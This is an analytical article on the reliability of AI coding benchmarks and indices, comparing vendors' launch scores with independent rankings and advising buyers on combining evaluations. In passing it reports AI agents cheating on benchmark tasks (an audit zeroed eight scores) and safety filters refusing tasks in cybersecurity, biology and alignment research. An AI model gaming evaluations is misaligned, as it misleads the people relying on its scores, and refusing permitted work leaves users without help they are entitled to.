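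Time horizons are useful for tracking progress over years but poor at distinguishing models of similar ability. METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the estimated speed of progress by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

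METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. It also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model with a long time horizon on tasks that a program can grade may not have good judgment on tasks that need an expert reader.

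### Choosing tasks that certain models fail

To avoid saturation, benchmark designers look for tasks that strong models fail. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* describes a set of 82 such tasks, selected from 6,627 candidates in 54 benchmarks. The designers ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro three times each in two harnesses, for 18 attempts per task. They kept a task only if at most six attempts succeeded. This left 1,311 tasks, which they then narrowed to the final 82.

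Many of those tasks were hard only because they were broken. An AI auditor reduced the list to 307, and human reviewers chose 100 and repaired or discarded the faulty ones. About a third of the hardest candidates the reviewers examined were broken. In one, the program that ran the task never sent the events the agent was supposed to respond to.

Filtering out tasks that certain models solve can bias a benchmark against those models. For example, models X and Y might each solve 50 of 100 tasks, including 30 that both solve. If the designers remove every task that X solves, Y solves 20 of the remaining 50 and scores 40%, while X scores zero, although both scored 50% on the full set.

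Harbor-Index's rule is much less strict. It keeps a task that one of the three models solves in all six attempts if the other two never solve it. Chance also weakens the rule's effect. If the three models together would solve a task 40% of the time in the long run, there is a 37% chance that they solve it at most six times in 18 independent attempts. The task then enters the benchmark, and the same models will do better on it the next time. But the rule will usually remove a task that all three solve half the time, while keeping one that only an outside model can solve.

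For the published results, the designers tested newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but still used Gemini 3.1. In their makers' own harnesses, GPT-5.5 solved about 25% of the tasks and Gemini about 12%. Some of that gap may be because Gemini 3.1 was also used to identify which tasks were hard. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the newer models probably share some weaknesses with their predecessors. It would be fairer to filter tasks using models that aren't in the ranking, or to draw the final tasks without looking at any model's results.

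### Who writes the tests and who pays for them

FrontierCode makes up a third of the Coding Agent Index and 15% of the Intelligence Index, and Cognition competes in the market its benchmark measures. The Decoder (2026) reported that Cognition had $492 million in annualised revenue, a valuation above $26 billion and customers including Goldman Sachs and the US military. In September 2026 Cognition launched SWE-2, a coding model that, according to LLM Reference, it built on Kimi K3. Unlike its rivals, Cognition can read FrontierCode's private tasks while it trains its own model.

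The results so far don't suggest that Cognition designed the test to favour itself. SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, third among the eight models in the company's comparison. On version 2.0 it scored 23.9% and fell to sixth. When Artificial Analysis ran FrontierCode 2.0, Opus 5.5 scored 46% and GPT-6 Astra 42%, nearly the same as Cognition's 45.5% and 42.8%. This is good evidence that Cognition reported its leading scores honestly. It doesn't show whether the maintainers' checks favour habits that Cognition's own customers like, because both companies used the same checks.

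Scale AI, which wrote SWE-Atlas-QnA, and Surge AI, which made GDP.pdf, both sell training data to AI developers. Sacra's *Vals AI Benchmark Fragmentation Risk* describes Surge's benchmarks as tied to that business. A data company gains when a benchmark exposes a weakness that its data could fix, so it has a reason to write hard tests in its own specialities, though not an obvious reason to prefer one lab's model.

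The index makers also sell services. Artificial Analysis offers custom benchmarking and advice. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross were early backers of the company, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*. For its separate cybersecurity index, Artificial Analysis (2026) formed an alliance with firms including NVIDIA and IBM, which also make models, and some partners contributed benchmarks.

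In *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a Latent Space podcast interview with the company's founders, George Cameron describes a "mystery shopper policy" under which the company opens accounts under other names and runs its tests so that labs can't identify it. This guards against a lab giving a known tester a faster or better version of its model than ordinary customers get, but not against commercial pressure over which benchmarks to include.

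Vals AI runs all its own evaluations and keeps six of the eight benchmarks in its index private. It earns money from evaluation software, and Sacra describes a product that turns a customer's own code into a private benchmark. Four search companies are partners in another Vals AI index, which ranks search tools, including theirs. Vals AI says it gives every provider the same settings and changes only the search tool.

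The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of research by Ho and colleagues, which Google DeepMind funded. Epoch AI says the index is its own independent product, and anyone who suspects it favours Google can rerun the public code with different benchmarks. Outsiders can't do this with an index that relies on private tasks.

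## Four launches in September 2026 checked against independent rankings

Four companies released new coding models in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic went first on 1 September, Google and Meta followed a day later, and OpenAI launched last. All four published a score on version 1.1 of DeepSWE, Datacurve's set of 113 long programming tasks, and Marie lined the scores up:

| Model | Company | DeepSWE 1.1 |
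|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

Going by this table, Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic was well behind. Artificial Analysis ranked the models differently that week on its Intelligence Index, which covers more than coding. Among the four launches, Fable 5.1 led with 65.7, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 62, GPT-6 Astra with 61.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 58.7. Anthropic's older Opus 5 was second overall. OpenAI printed most of these index scores in its launch table, although its new model trails in them. Muse Spark, Astra and Gemini are in the same order on both lists. The main puzzle is why Fable 5.1 is last in the table and first on the index.

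### Fresh runs and copied scores

None of the four launch tables includes all four models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) compares Muse Spark with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 but leaves out Fable 5.1, which was released a day earlier. OpenAI's table includes Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash but not Muse Spark.

The companies differed in how much they disclosed about testing their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Fable 5.1's 67.4% as an average over five trials, with maximum effort as the standard setting, but its DeepSWE section does not name the harness. Meta ran Muse Spark at max effort in mini-SWE-agent, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026). OpenAI says that its reported scores are the highest its models achieved at any effort level.

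The companies relied heavily on copied scores for their rivals' models. According to Marie's description of its methodology note, Google took other companies' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard and their Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from that benchmark's leaderboard. Meta also took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve. Tenten reports that for other benchmarks, Meta used the highest comparable score from its own runs, official leaderboards and the rivals' reports.

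OpenAI does not give a source for most of its rivals' scores, but many match Anthropic's to the decimal. Both companies list Fable 5.1 at 67.4% on DeepSWE and at 63.6% and 50.9% on the two parts of FrontierCode 1.1. Marie says the Terminal-Bench 4.0 row also repeated Anthropic's scores, 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5. A copy of OpenAI's page from 5 September has 44.5% and 52.6%, so OpenAI may have revised the row. For other rows, OpenAI tested the Claude models itself or used results that a benchmark's creators had reproduced, so its table combines at least three kinds of evidence.

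Copying a public score is acceptable, and Marie points out that it can be fairer than testing a rival in an unfamiliar harness. The risk is that the new model gets a fresh run with the best settings while its rivals keep older scores from weaker setups.

Readers can also mistake a vendor's benchmark run for an independent one. Tenten's article originally described Meta's comparison as a third-party leaderboard result, and its editors corrected this on 4 September.

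### One model in four tables

Opus 5 appears in all four companies' comparisons, so it is useful for checking the numbers. The Google column comes from a transcription in Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026), and Marie reports the Meta scores.

| Opus 5 on | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | 51.8% | 52.6% | – |
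| OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | 26.9% | – | 26.9% | 50.3% |

The Terminal-Bench scores are nearly identical. The other two benchmarks don't test coding, but they show what can happen when a company copies a score without its test conditions.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer, and the scores above give partial credit for unfinished tasks. Anthropic used the benchmark's August release with later repairs, including fixes to task setup and grading that it had reported to the benchmark's authors. It warned that its results were not directly comparable with those from earlier releases. Google copied Anthropic's 75.4%. OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work offline, under the official settings, and says it did not use Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. The 5.2-point difference between 75.4% and 70.2% therefore does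 not mean that either company reported a false score.

The AutomationBench discrepancy is harder to explain. Anthropic took its 26.9% from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks. Meta also reported a much higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol than Anthropic did (46.7% compared with 19.6%), so whatever differed affected both models. Meta may have used different tasks, a different harness or a different scoring method.

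Comparing each new model with Opus 5 in the same table roughly corrects for differences between the companies' tables. On OSWorld, Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 2.5 points in Anthropic's table and GPT-6 Astra beat it by 2.4 points in OpenAI's, so the two new models are nearly level on this measure, although their reported scores of 77.9% and 72.6% are 5.3 points apart. On AutomationBench, Astra led Opus 5 by 14.5 points in OpenAI's table while Muse Spark trailed it by 0.9 points in Meta's, even though Muse Spark's reported score of 49.4% is 8 points higher than Astra's 41.4%.

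This correction assumes that a change in conditions affects every model about equally, but the harness experiments showed that this is often untrue. The correction is better for identifying unreliable comparisons than for producing corrected scores.

The discrepancies don't consistently help the company that published them. Google published the highest of the three OSWorld scores for Opus 5 beside 59.0% for its own model. Meta reported an AutomationBench score for Opus 5 almost twice the one Anthropic reported, which put Opus 5 ahead of Meta's own Muse Spark.

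### The public DeepSWE leaderboard

Datacurve runs every model on its current leaderboard in mini-SWE-agent, without internet access, and repeats the full set of tasks four times. Epoch AI adds that timeouts and overfull context windows count as failures, but errors by the model's provider don't count. This makes the leaderboard a much better basis for comparing models than four separate launches.

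According to Tenten, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort and Opus 5 at max effort led the leaderboard on 4 September with 74% each, and GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort had 73%. Muse Spark 1.3 was missing, and Tenten mentions no entry for Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The leaderboard therefore clearly supports only one of the four launch scores, Google's 73.7%.

Google's table puts Opus 5 ahead of its joint leader, Gemini, by 74.0% to 73.7%, while OpenAI's puts Gemini ahead by 73.8% to 73.7%. The 0.3-point difference in Opus 5's score between the two tables equals about one attempt out of 452 (four runs of 113 tasks).

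Meta's test conditions were close to the leaderboard's, because Meta used the same harness and compared its model at its max setting with rivals at theirs. But Meta published no margin of error for its 75.4%. It also said at launch that max reasoning would come later, after more safety testing, so customers could not yet use the variant that Meta had tested.

A June copy of the leaderboard, posted by theanonymousone (2026) in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, gives margins of ±4 points for Fable 5 and ±6 points for GPT-5.5. *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*, a write-up of an outside test, labels the leaderboard's margins as 95% confidence intervals. Epoch AI describes the interval as covering variation between runs, so it does not reflect how scores might differ if Datacurve had written a different set of 113 tasks.

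If each of two scores has a 4-point margin, the difference between them has a margin of about 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points. Muse Spark, Astra and Gemini are within 1.7 points of each other, or about two tasks, so their order means very little. Fable 5.1 trails them by 6.3 to 8.0 points, which is more than run-to-run noise would normally produce, so it probably did worse on these tasks. It is less certain to do worse on 113 new tasks, because with a single attempt per task the margin around a score of 74% is about 8 points.

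### Why Fable 5.1 came last

Anthropic's choice of setup could have lowered Fable 5.1's score, but it probably wasn't the only cause. In June, Datacurve's own run of the earlier Fable 5 gave 70%, also below the 74% that Opus 5 later reached. Both Fable models seem to be weaker than Opus 5 on DeepSWE.

Anthropic blames the grading for the points Fable 5.1 lost on DeepSWE. After reading failed attempts, it concluded that the hidden tests often fit only one reference solution. It says the model sometimes failed because it checked inputs or raised errors where the task didn't ask for it, even though its code was at least as good. Epoch AI describes the tests as checking a program's behaviour rather than a particular implementation. Both accounts can be right, because a test of behaviour can reject an unexpected error message. But Anthropic doesn't say how many failures it reviewed or how many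 it considered unfair, so readers can't correct the score.

The TestJack audit found the opposite fault in DeepSWE, tests that let wrong patches pass. The two faults could affect models differently. Strict tests would lower the score of a model that adds unrequested checks, while weak tests would raise the score of one that skips implied requirements. Nobody has published an audit of these four models that measures both effects.

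Anthropic's announcement did not include Fable 5.1's DeepSWE result. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) goes through the seven benchmarks in the launch table, and DeepSWE is not one of them. The row labelled as coding was CursorBench 3.2, on which Fable 5.1 led with 73.4%. A DeepSWE row would have put Fable 5.1 below both Fable 5 and Opus 5. The omission changed the impression the table gave, but it does not establish Anthropic's reason for it, and the company published the score in its system card the same day.

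### Matching the independent results

The table below compares the launch scores with the closest independent measurements. A dash means none of the sources named here gives a score.

| Measurement | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1, launch score | 67.4% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| DeepSWE 1.1, public leaderboard, 4 September | – | 74% | – | not listed |
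| Intelligence Index, early September | 65.7 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 62 |
| Coding Agent Index 1.4 | – | 61.2 | 67.0 | – |
| Vals Index, 30 September to 6 October | 65.8% | – | 63.1% | 58.2% |

The Coding Agent Index is the most relevant of the three indices but has the most gaps. A November score for Fable 5.1 or Muse Spark would not fill them, because Artificial Analysis had changed the mix of benchmarks by then.

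Gemini is level with Astra on DeepSWE but 5.8 points behind on the index, which averaged an earlier release of DeepSWE with Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA. If the two models were also level on the earlier DeepSWE, Gemini trailed by an average of 8.7 points on the other two tests.

Opus 5 scored 68.1 on the same index and Fable 5 scored 67.2, so two older Claude models were slightly ahead of Astra, which OpenAI called "the best model for software engineering to date". A 1.1-point deficit on the index could easily be chance, but OpenAI's claim is also hard to justify from its own coding table, where Astra led three of the six rows.

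Some scores changed sharply within weeks. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 58.7 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, but Tabbit found it at 41 on version 4.3.2 on 20 September. The change of version probably explains the drop. Comparing Gemini's 41 with Astra's 61.2 from version 4.1.1 would give a 20-point gap, but the gap between the two models on that version was 2.5 points.

Fable 5.1's score on the Vals Index also fell. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave it 67.9% on 1 September. Vals AI was quoting 65.8% by 30 September, and a copy of the model's page from 12 November lists 63.3%. The October update of the index could explain the second fall but not the first, and the page gives no reason for either. The late-September figures in the table are therefore the best match for the October scores of Astra and Muse Spark, and they reduce Fable 5.1's lead over Astra from 4.7 points to 2.7.

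### Different tasks

Some of the disagreement remains even when the scores come from a benchmark's own maker. Cursor, which tests every model on CursorBench in its own harness, gave Fable 5.1 73.4% at max effort and Gemini 3.8 Flash 69.2% at high effort. Fable 5.1 therefore leads by 4.2 points on CursorBench, but it trails by 6.3 on DeepSWE. CursorBench's tasks reflect how people work in Cursor, while Datacurve invented DeepSWE's tasks for open-source projects. The harnesses also differ, so the tasks may not explain the whole 10.5-point swing.

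Terminal-Bench gives a clearer example. In Google's table, Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Opus 5 by 0.3 points on version 2.1 (89.4% to 89.1%) and loses by 32.7 points on version 4.0 (19.1% to 51.8%). Chance can't plausibly explain a change that large. Both models were near the maximum score on version 2.1, and version 4.0 has harder tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs, where Opus 5 is much stronger. Version 4.0 also has an eight-hour time limit and larger machines, but these should have made the tasks easier to finish.

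### Different conditions

On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction to avoid excessive test files and "unrelated cleanup", and to aim for code that maintainers would merge. OpenAI says the instruction resembles one in Codex and was not optimised for the benchmark.

Anthropic had found that Fable 5.1 lost marks on FrontierCode for small, unrequested changes outside the task. An instruction to be brief reduced these changes, but Anthropic reported its scores without that instruction. On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, Astra scored 53.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%. Some or all of Astra's 2.4-point lead could come from the instruction. Each company had a reasonable case for its choice, since OpenAI's test was closer to what Codex users get and Anthropic's was closer to the official benchmark.

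Scores also depend on how evaluators handle tasks blocked by safety filters. When Fable 5.1's filters blocked a task, Vals AI switched to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with these substitutions, but its score drops to 79.0% if the substituted tasks count as failures. Vals AI measured Gemini 3.8 Flash at 81.3% on the same benchmark, according to a review by IntuitionLabs that took the figure from a benchmark tracker. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on how the substituted tasks are counted.

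Gemini's 81.3% is also 8.1 points below Google's figure for the same version. Google doesn't describe its tests in enough detail to show whether the harness, the effort level or the machines caused the difference.

### Different weights

Fable 5.1's lead over Gemini in a broad average can't be due to how the benchmarks are weighted. In OpenAI's table, Gemini leads Fable 5.1 by 6.4 points on DeepSWE but trails it by 36.7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Gemini would lead in an average of the two benchmarks only if DeepSWE had more than 85% of the weight.

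The comparison between Astra and Opus 5 depends more on how an index is built. Version 1.5 of the Coding Agent Index adopted Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE 1.1, on which Astra leads by 5.3 and 0.4 points in OpenAI's table. If Artificial Analysis had measured the same gaps, Opus 5 would have needed to lead SWE-Atlas-QnA by more than 5.7 points to stay ahead with the three benchmarks weighted equally. If SWE-Atlas-QnA had counted for half of the index and the others for a quarter each, a lead of just over 2.9 points would have been enough.

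Muse Spark and Astra also changed places between indices, with Muse Spark about a point ahead on the Intelligence Index and 5 points behind on the Vals Index. The Vals Index gives more weight to finance than to coding, but it also has different tests, a different tester and a date one month later. Separating the effect of the weights from these other differences would require both models' scores on every component of both indices.

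### Chance

Several of the companies' advertised leads were too small to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points. Anthropic reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for its own scores, but this figure matches a calculation that counts all 660 or 990 attempts as separate tasks, so the true uncertainty is considerably larger.

Chance can also combine with any of the other causes. If Fable 5.1 trails Astra by 6.7 points on DeepSWE, two points might come from chance, two from Anthropic's setup and the rest from the tasks, but many other splits fit the published scores equally well. Running both models repeatedly in one harness would isolate the effect of the setup, and results for each task would then allow a paired test.

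### Where the independent results support the companies

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that Gemini 3.8 Flash outperforms "most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE at a fraction of the cost. On the public leaderboard, it was level with the leader but only about a point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its price per token was well below those of Opus 5 and Sol. Overall, Google claimed only that the model was "often approaching the performance of higher-cost frontier models", which fits its fourth place among these four models on the Intelligence Index.

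Anthropic's case for Fable 5.1 also has outside support beyond the Intelligence Index. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, ran models three times on each of 21 coding tasks. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 tied for first with 58 of 63 successful runs. Fable 5.1's runs cost $75 in total, compared with $120 for Opus 5 and $146 for Fable 5, which supports Anthropic's claim that the new model is cheaper to use than its predecessor. The test is small and did not include the other three September models. Still, Fable 5.1's tie for first is good evidence that its last place on DeepSWE doesn't reflect weak coding in general.

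OpenAI's Astra scored above GPT-5.6 Sol on both Artificial Analysis indices, but only by 0.3 points on the Intelligence Index and 1.9 on the Coding Agent Index. OpenAI reported a much larger gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0, from 37.3% to 57.9%. The older indices may have been too close to saturation to measure that improvement.

The independent rankings support a more modest claim for Meta than the DeepSWE table suggests. Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, which places it among the strongest models available that week. Its first place on DeepSWE came from Meta's own run, and it later scored 5 points below Astra on the Vals Index.

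### A second check in November

By late November all but one of the four companies had a newer flagship in the rankings, and two independent testers again disagreed about the order. Artificial Analysis placed Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had just launched a benchmark called GDPx. In Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, the order at the top is reversed:

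| Model | Artificial Analysis | GDPx rank | GDPx score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st | 2nd | 16.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2nd | 1st | 19.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | 6th | 10.1% |

GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design and biology to quantitative trading. SemiAnalysis picked fields where it expects the strongest AI to have the most impact, and argues that choosing them by their share of the economy is a mistake. The Vals Index uses almost exactly that approach to set its weights. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what an index is for.

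Software engineering is only one of the 11 fields in GDPx. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering, so a buyer who picked a coding model from the overall ranking could have made a poor choice. In its own coding tests, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon performed about as well as Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task.

Refusals also affect the GDPx scores. Safety filters sometimes stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from doing tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). Kan and colleagues therefore published a second leaderboard that leaves out these fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both versions defensible, since a refusal makes a model less useful but is weak evidence about its ability. Because the second leaderboard changes both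 the fields and the grading, the difference between the two doesn't measure how much refusals alone lowered each model's score.

Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 on GDPx equals about six tasks. If every task were pass or fail, each score would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the two testers' disagreement over first place may be due to chance. Neon's 9.2-point deficit to Astra is harder to attribute to chance, and both testers rank Neon below the other two overall.

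Many users were praising Neon at the time. Kan and colleagues reply that most of them weren't working on problems hard enough to reveal the difference. They don't test this explanation, but if it is correct, users with ordinary problems have little reason to choose a model by its GDPx rank.

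## How to choose and combine fair coding evaluations

Independent testers will probably keep disagreeing because they measure different things. Someone picking a coding agent can still choose fairly by deciding in advance what evidence would settle the question, collecting it for every candidate, and then trying the closest candidates on their own code. The order matters because any decision made after the scores are in is another chance to favour the agent somebody already liked.

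### Name the decision

"Which model is best at coding?" has no single answer, so a fair evaluation needs a question narrow enough to test, such as "Which of these two agents should repair bugs in our payroll system, with a developer checking every patch?" From that question, evaluators can decide what kind of tasks to look for and how much an untidy but working patch matters.

Each candidate also has to be an exact agent variant, including its effort setting. Otherwise, a company may choose an agent for its score at maximum effort and then run it at medium effort to save money.

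Before any test, the buyer should also write down the smallest advantage that would change the decision. Jarmak (2026) recommends this in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* so that nobody can decide afterwards that whatever gap appeared was big enough. In one of Jarmak's tests, on five tasks, one setup led another by 5.4 points because of a 30-point gap on a single task. When Jarmak ran each setup three times, the lead shrank to 0.35 points and the gap on that task disappeared.

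### Choose the benchmarks and weights before seeing the scores

Three equally good models can each finish first, depending on which benchmarks someone selects. A buyer's selection can skew the result as easily as a vendor's, so the benchmarks and their weights should be final before anyone looks up the candidates' scores. If the buyer has already seen the scores, a colleague who hasn't can choose instead.

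Four requirements narrow the list:

- The benchmarks should come from different authors, because one author's tasks tend to share the same habits and mistakes.
- At least one should have a private test set, which models are much less likely to have memorised.
- Someone should have published an audit, so that the buyer knows roughly how many tasks are faulty and how often agents cheated.
- The best score should leave room above it, as the top scores on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro no longer do.

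*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, includes the kind of audit worth looking for in a coding evaluation. Its makers reviewed all 2,912 attempts behind a leaderboard of 14 models for cheating and set eight scores to zero. The largest correction lowered a model's average by 0.13 points, and no rank changed. They add that finding no cheating in an attempt doesn't prove there was none.

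A second benchmark of the same kind adds little. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, collected the scores of 118 models on 114 benchmarks and found that eight underlying dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation. Smola recommends matching every benchmark to the most similar one in a candidate set, then choosing the set with the best total match. This method is unlikely to choose two benchmarks that nearly duplicate each other, because the second would barely improve the total.

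Smola aims to predict a model's scores on benchmarks it hasn't been tested on, which isn't quite what a buyer needs. A benchmark unlike all the others would rank low on Smola's list, but it could be the closest to the buyer's work.

The weight of each kind of task should also reflect how much of the team's time it takes. If a team spends half its time repairing bugs, bug repair should have about half the weight. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows how the time is divided.

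### Match the conditions and record the gaps

Scores are safest to compare when they come from a single tester, because different testers often disclose too little for anyone to match their conditions. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored eight well-known agent benchmark papers on how fully they described their tests, and the average was 0.38 out of 1. None of the papers gave the cost of running the models, and none fully specified the software environment. One person did the scoring in a single pass, so the 0.38 is rough.

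A score produced under clearly different conditions should go into the buyer's table as missing, with the reason beside it. A benchmark should stay in the table even when one candidate has no score, because dropping it rewards a company for leaving out a bad result. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) sensibly records whatever is missing from its own evidence as unknown instead of guessing.

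The buyer can then try the lowest and highest plausible scores in the blank cell. If the same agent wins with both, the missing score doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, someone has to run the missing test.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose that three agents take three benchmarks. The last three columns combine the scores in different ways, all with equal weights.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | Plain average | Average rank | Average standardised score |
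|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70.0 | 2.3 | −0.36 |
| K | 40 | 74 | 83 | 65.7 | 1.3 | +0.85 |
| L | 20 | 72 | 81 | 57.7 | 2.3 | −0.50 |

To standardise a score, the buyer subtracts the benchmark's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives every benchmark the same spread.

J wins on the plain average because it beats K by 20 points on benchmark 1. K wins on the other two measures because it leads on benchmarks 2 and 3, though by only 4 and 3 points. Ranking counts a 3-point lead as much as a 20-point lead. Standardising has a similar effect here because it magnifies the small gaps on benchmarks 2 and 3, which could easily be due to chance. Both methods also depend on which other agents are in the table, so adding a fourth agent could change the order of J and K, which cannot happen with plain averages.

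The plain average is unreliable when scores are missing. If K had no score on benchmark 1, the average of its other two would be 78.5, and it would rank first because the hardest benchmark was left out. Ranks and standardised scores are less sensitive to a benchmark's difficulty, but they still depend on which other models were tested on each benchmark.

The fourth method, used by Ho and colleagues, is a statistical model that estimates each agent's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A high score on an easy benchmark then counts for less, and an agent that skipped the hard ones gains little. The method works only if scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the agent did, so a company's agent will still be rated too highly if the company hides its worst results.

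In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) tested several methods on 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. About 90% of the possible scores were missing. They hid groups of related benchmarks, ranked the models using the rest, and compared that ranking with the models' order on the hidden benchmarks. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Each column covers a different set of models and hidden benchmarks, so values are comparable only within a column.

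| Method | Models with at least three scores on ten core benchmarks | Models with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Single common factor, with gaps filled by averages | 0.752 | 0.652 |
| Straight-line ability model, reported scores only | 0.849 | 0.815 |
| S-curve ability model, equal weights | 0.840 | 0.799 |
| Balance of Benchmarks | 0.839 | 0.802 |

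Filling in missing scores with averages was clearly the worst method. The others performed similarly, especially for models with more scores, so a simple average of standardised scores did almost as well as the best.

Balance of Benchmarks is an S-curve model that also reduces the influence of overlapping benchmarks. A language model converts each benchmark's description into a point in space, so that similar descriptions lie close together. The weight of benchmark i is then proportional to

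1 / Σ_j exp( −d_ij² / 2h² )

where d_ij is the distance between the descriptions of benchmarks i and j, and h sets how close two of them must be to count as neighbours. The sum includes the benchmark itself. If a benchmark has four exact copies and no other neighbours, the sum is 5 and each of the five entries gets a fifth of the normal weight.

Lin and Lin tested this by adding four copies of one benchmark at a time. Models moved an average of 5.9 places with standardised averages, 1.9 with the equal-weight S-curve model, and 0.6 with Balance of Benchmarks, although the largest move was still 44 places. When only a quarter of the models scored on the original also had scores on the copies, Balance of Benchmarks did slightly worse than equal weights (0.76 places against 0.68). Lin and Lin then calculated the weights separately for each model, using the benchmarks on which it had reported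 scores, and this cut the movement to 0.15 places.

They also found that using every benchmark instead of the ten core ones improved the match with the hidden results by about 0.036 in the larger group. When they removed 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in test conditions, the gain fell to 0.024 and was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so adding more scores is a weak substitute for matching the conditions.

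A buyer comparing two or three agents on four benchmarks can use a weighted average, which is easy to explain. The buyer doesn't need a statistical model and wouldn't have enough data to fit one. If two benchmarks overlap heavily, the buyer can first average their scores into one.

### Try to overturn the result

The next step is to drop each benchmark in turn and recalculate. In the J and K example, J has the higher plain average with all three benchmarks and when either benchmark 2 or benchmark 3 is dropped. Without benchmark 1, K leads 78.5 to 75.0.

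J's lead depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. J is 20 points ahead on benchmark 1 and an average of 3.5 points behind on the other two. If those two share the remaining weight equally, the agents tie when benchmark 1 has a weight of 3.5 / (20 + 3.5), or about 15%. J wins at any higher weight, and the buyer can judge whether benchmark 1 should count for that much by looking at the kind of work it tests.

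If a reasonable change of weights reverses the order, or if the lead is within the margin of error, the public evidence doesn't show which of the two agents is better. The buyer can then choose the cheaper agent or run a trial.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A private trial that only counts the patches that pass the company's tests would miss much of what developers care about. The best evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), which found that maintainers would turn down about half of the patches that pass.

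METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They decided whether to accept it, gave a main reason for any rejection, and recorded how long the review took.

METR also mixed in 47 patches that human programmers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward (standard error 2.7).

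Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. GPT-5 had noticeably more trouble with code quality than the Claude models, so reviewing patches by hand can change how two agents rank as well as lower their scores.

The maintainers reviewed few patches that had failed the tests, and METR counted all failures as rejections. To check this assumption, METR had them review 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch in only one task.

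A company's own trial can partly avoid the study's limits. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and could have recognised old human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current agents.

### A trial on one's own code

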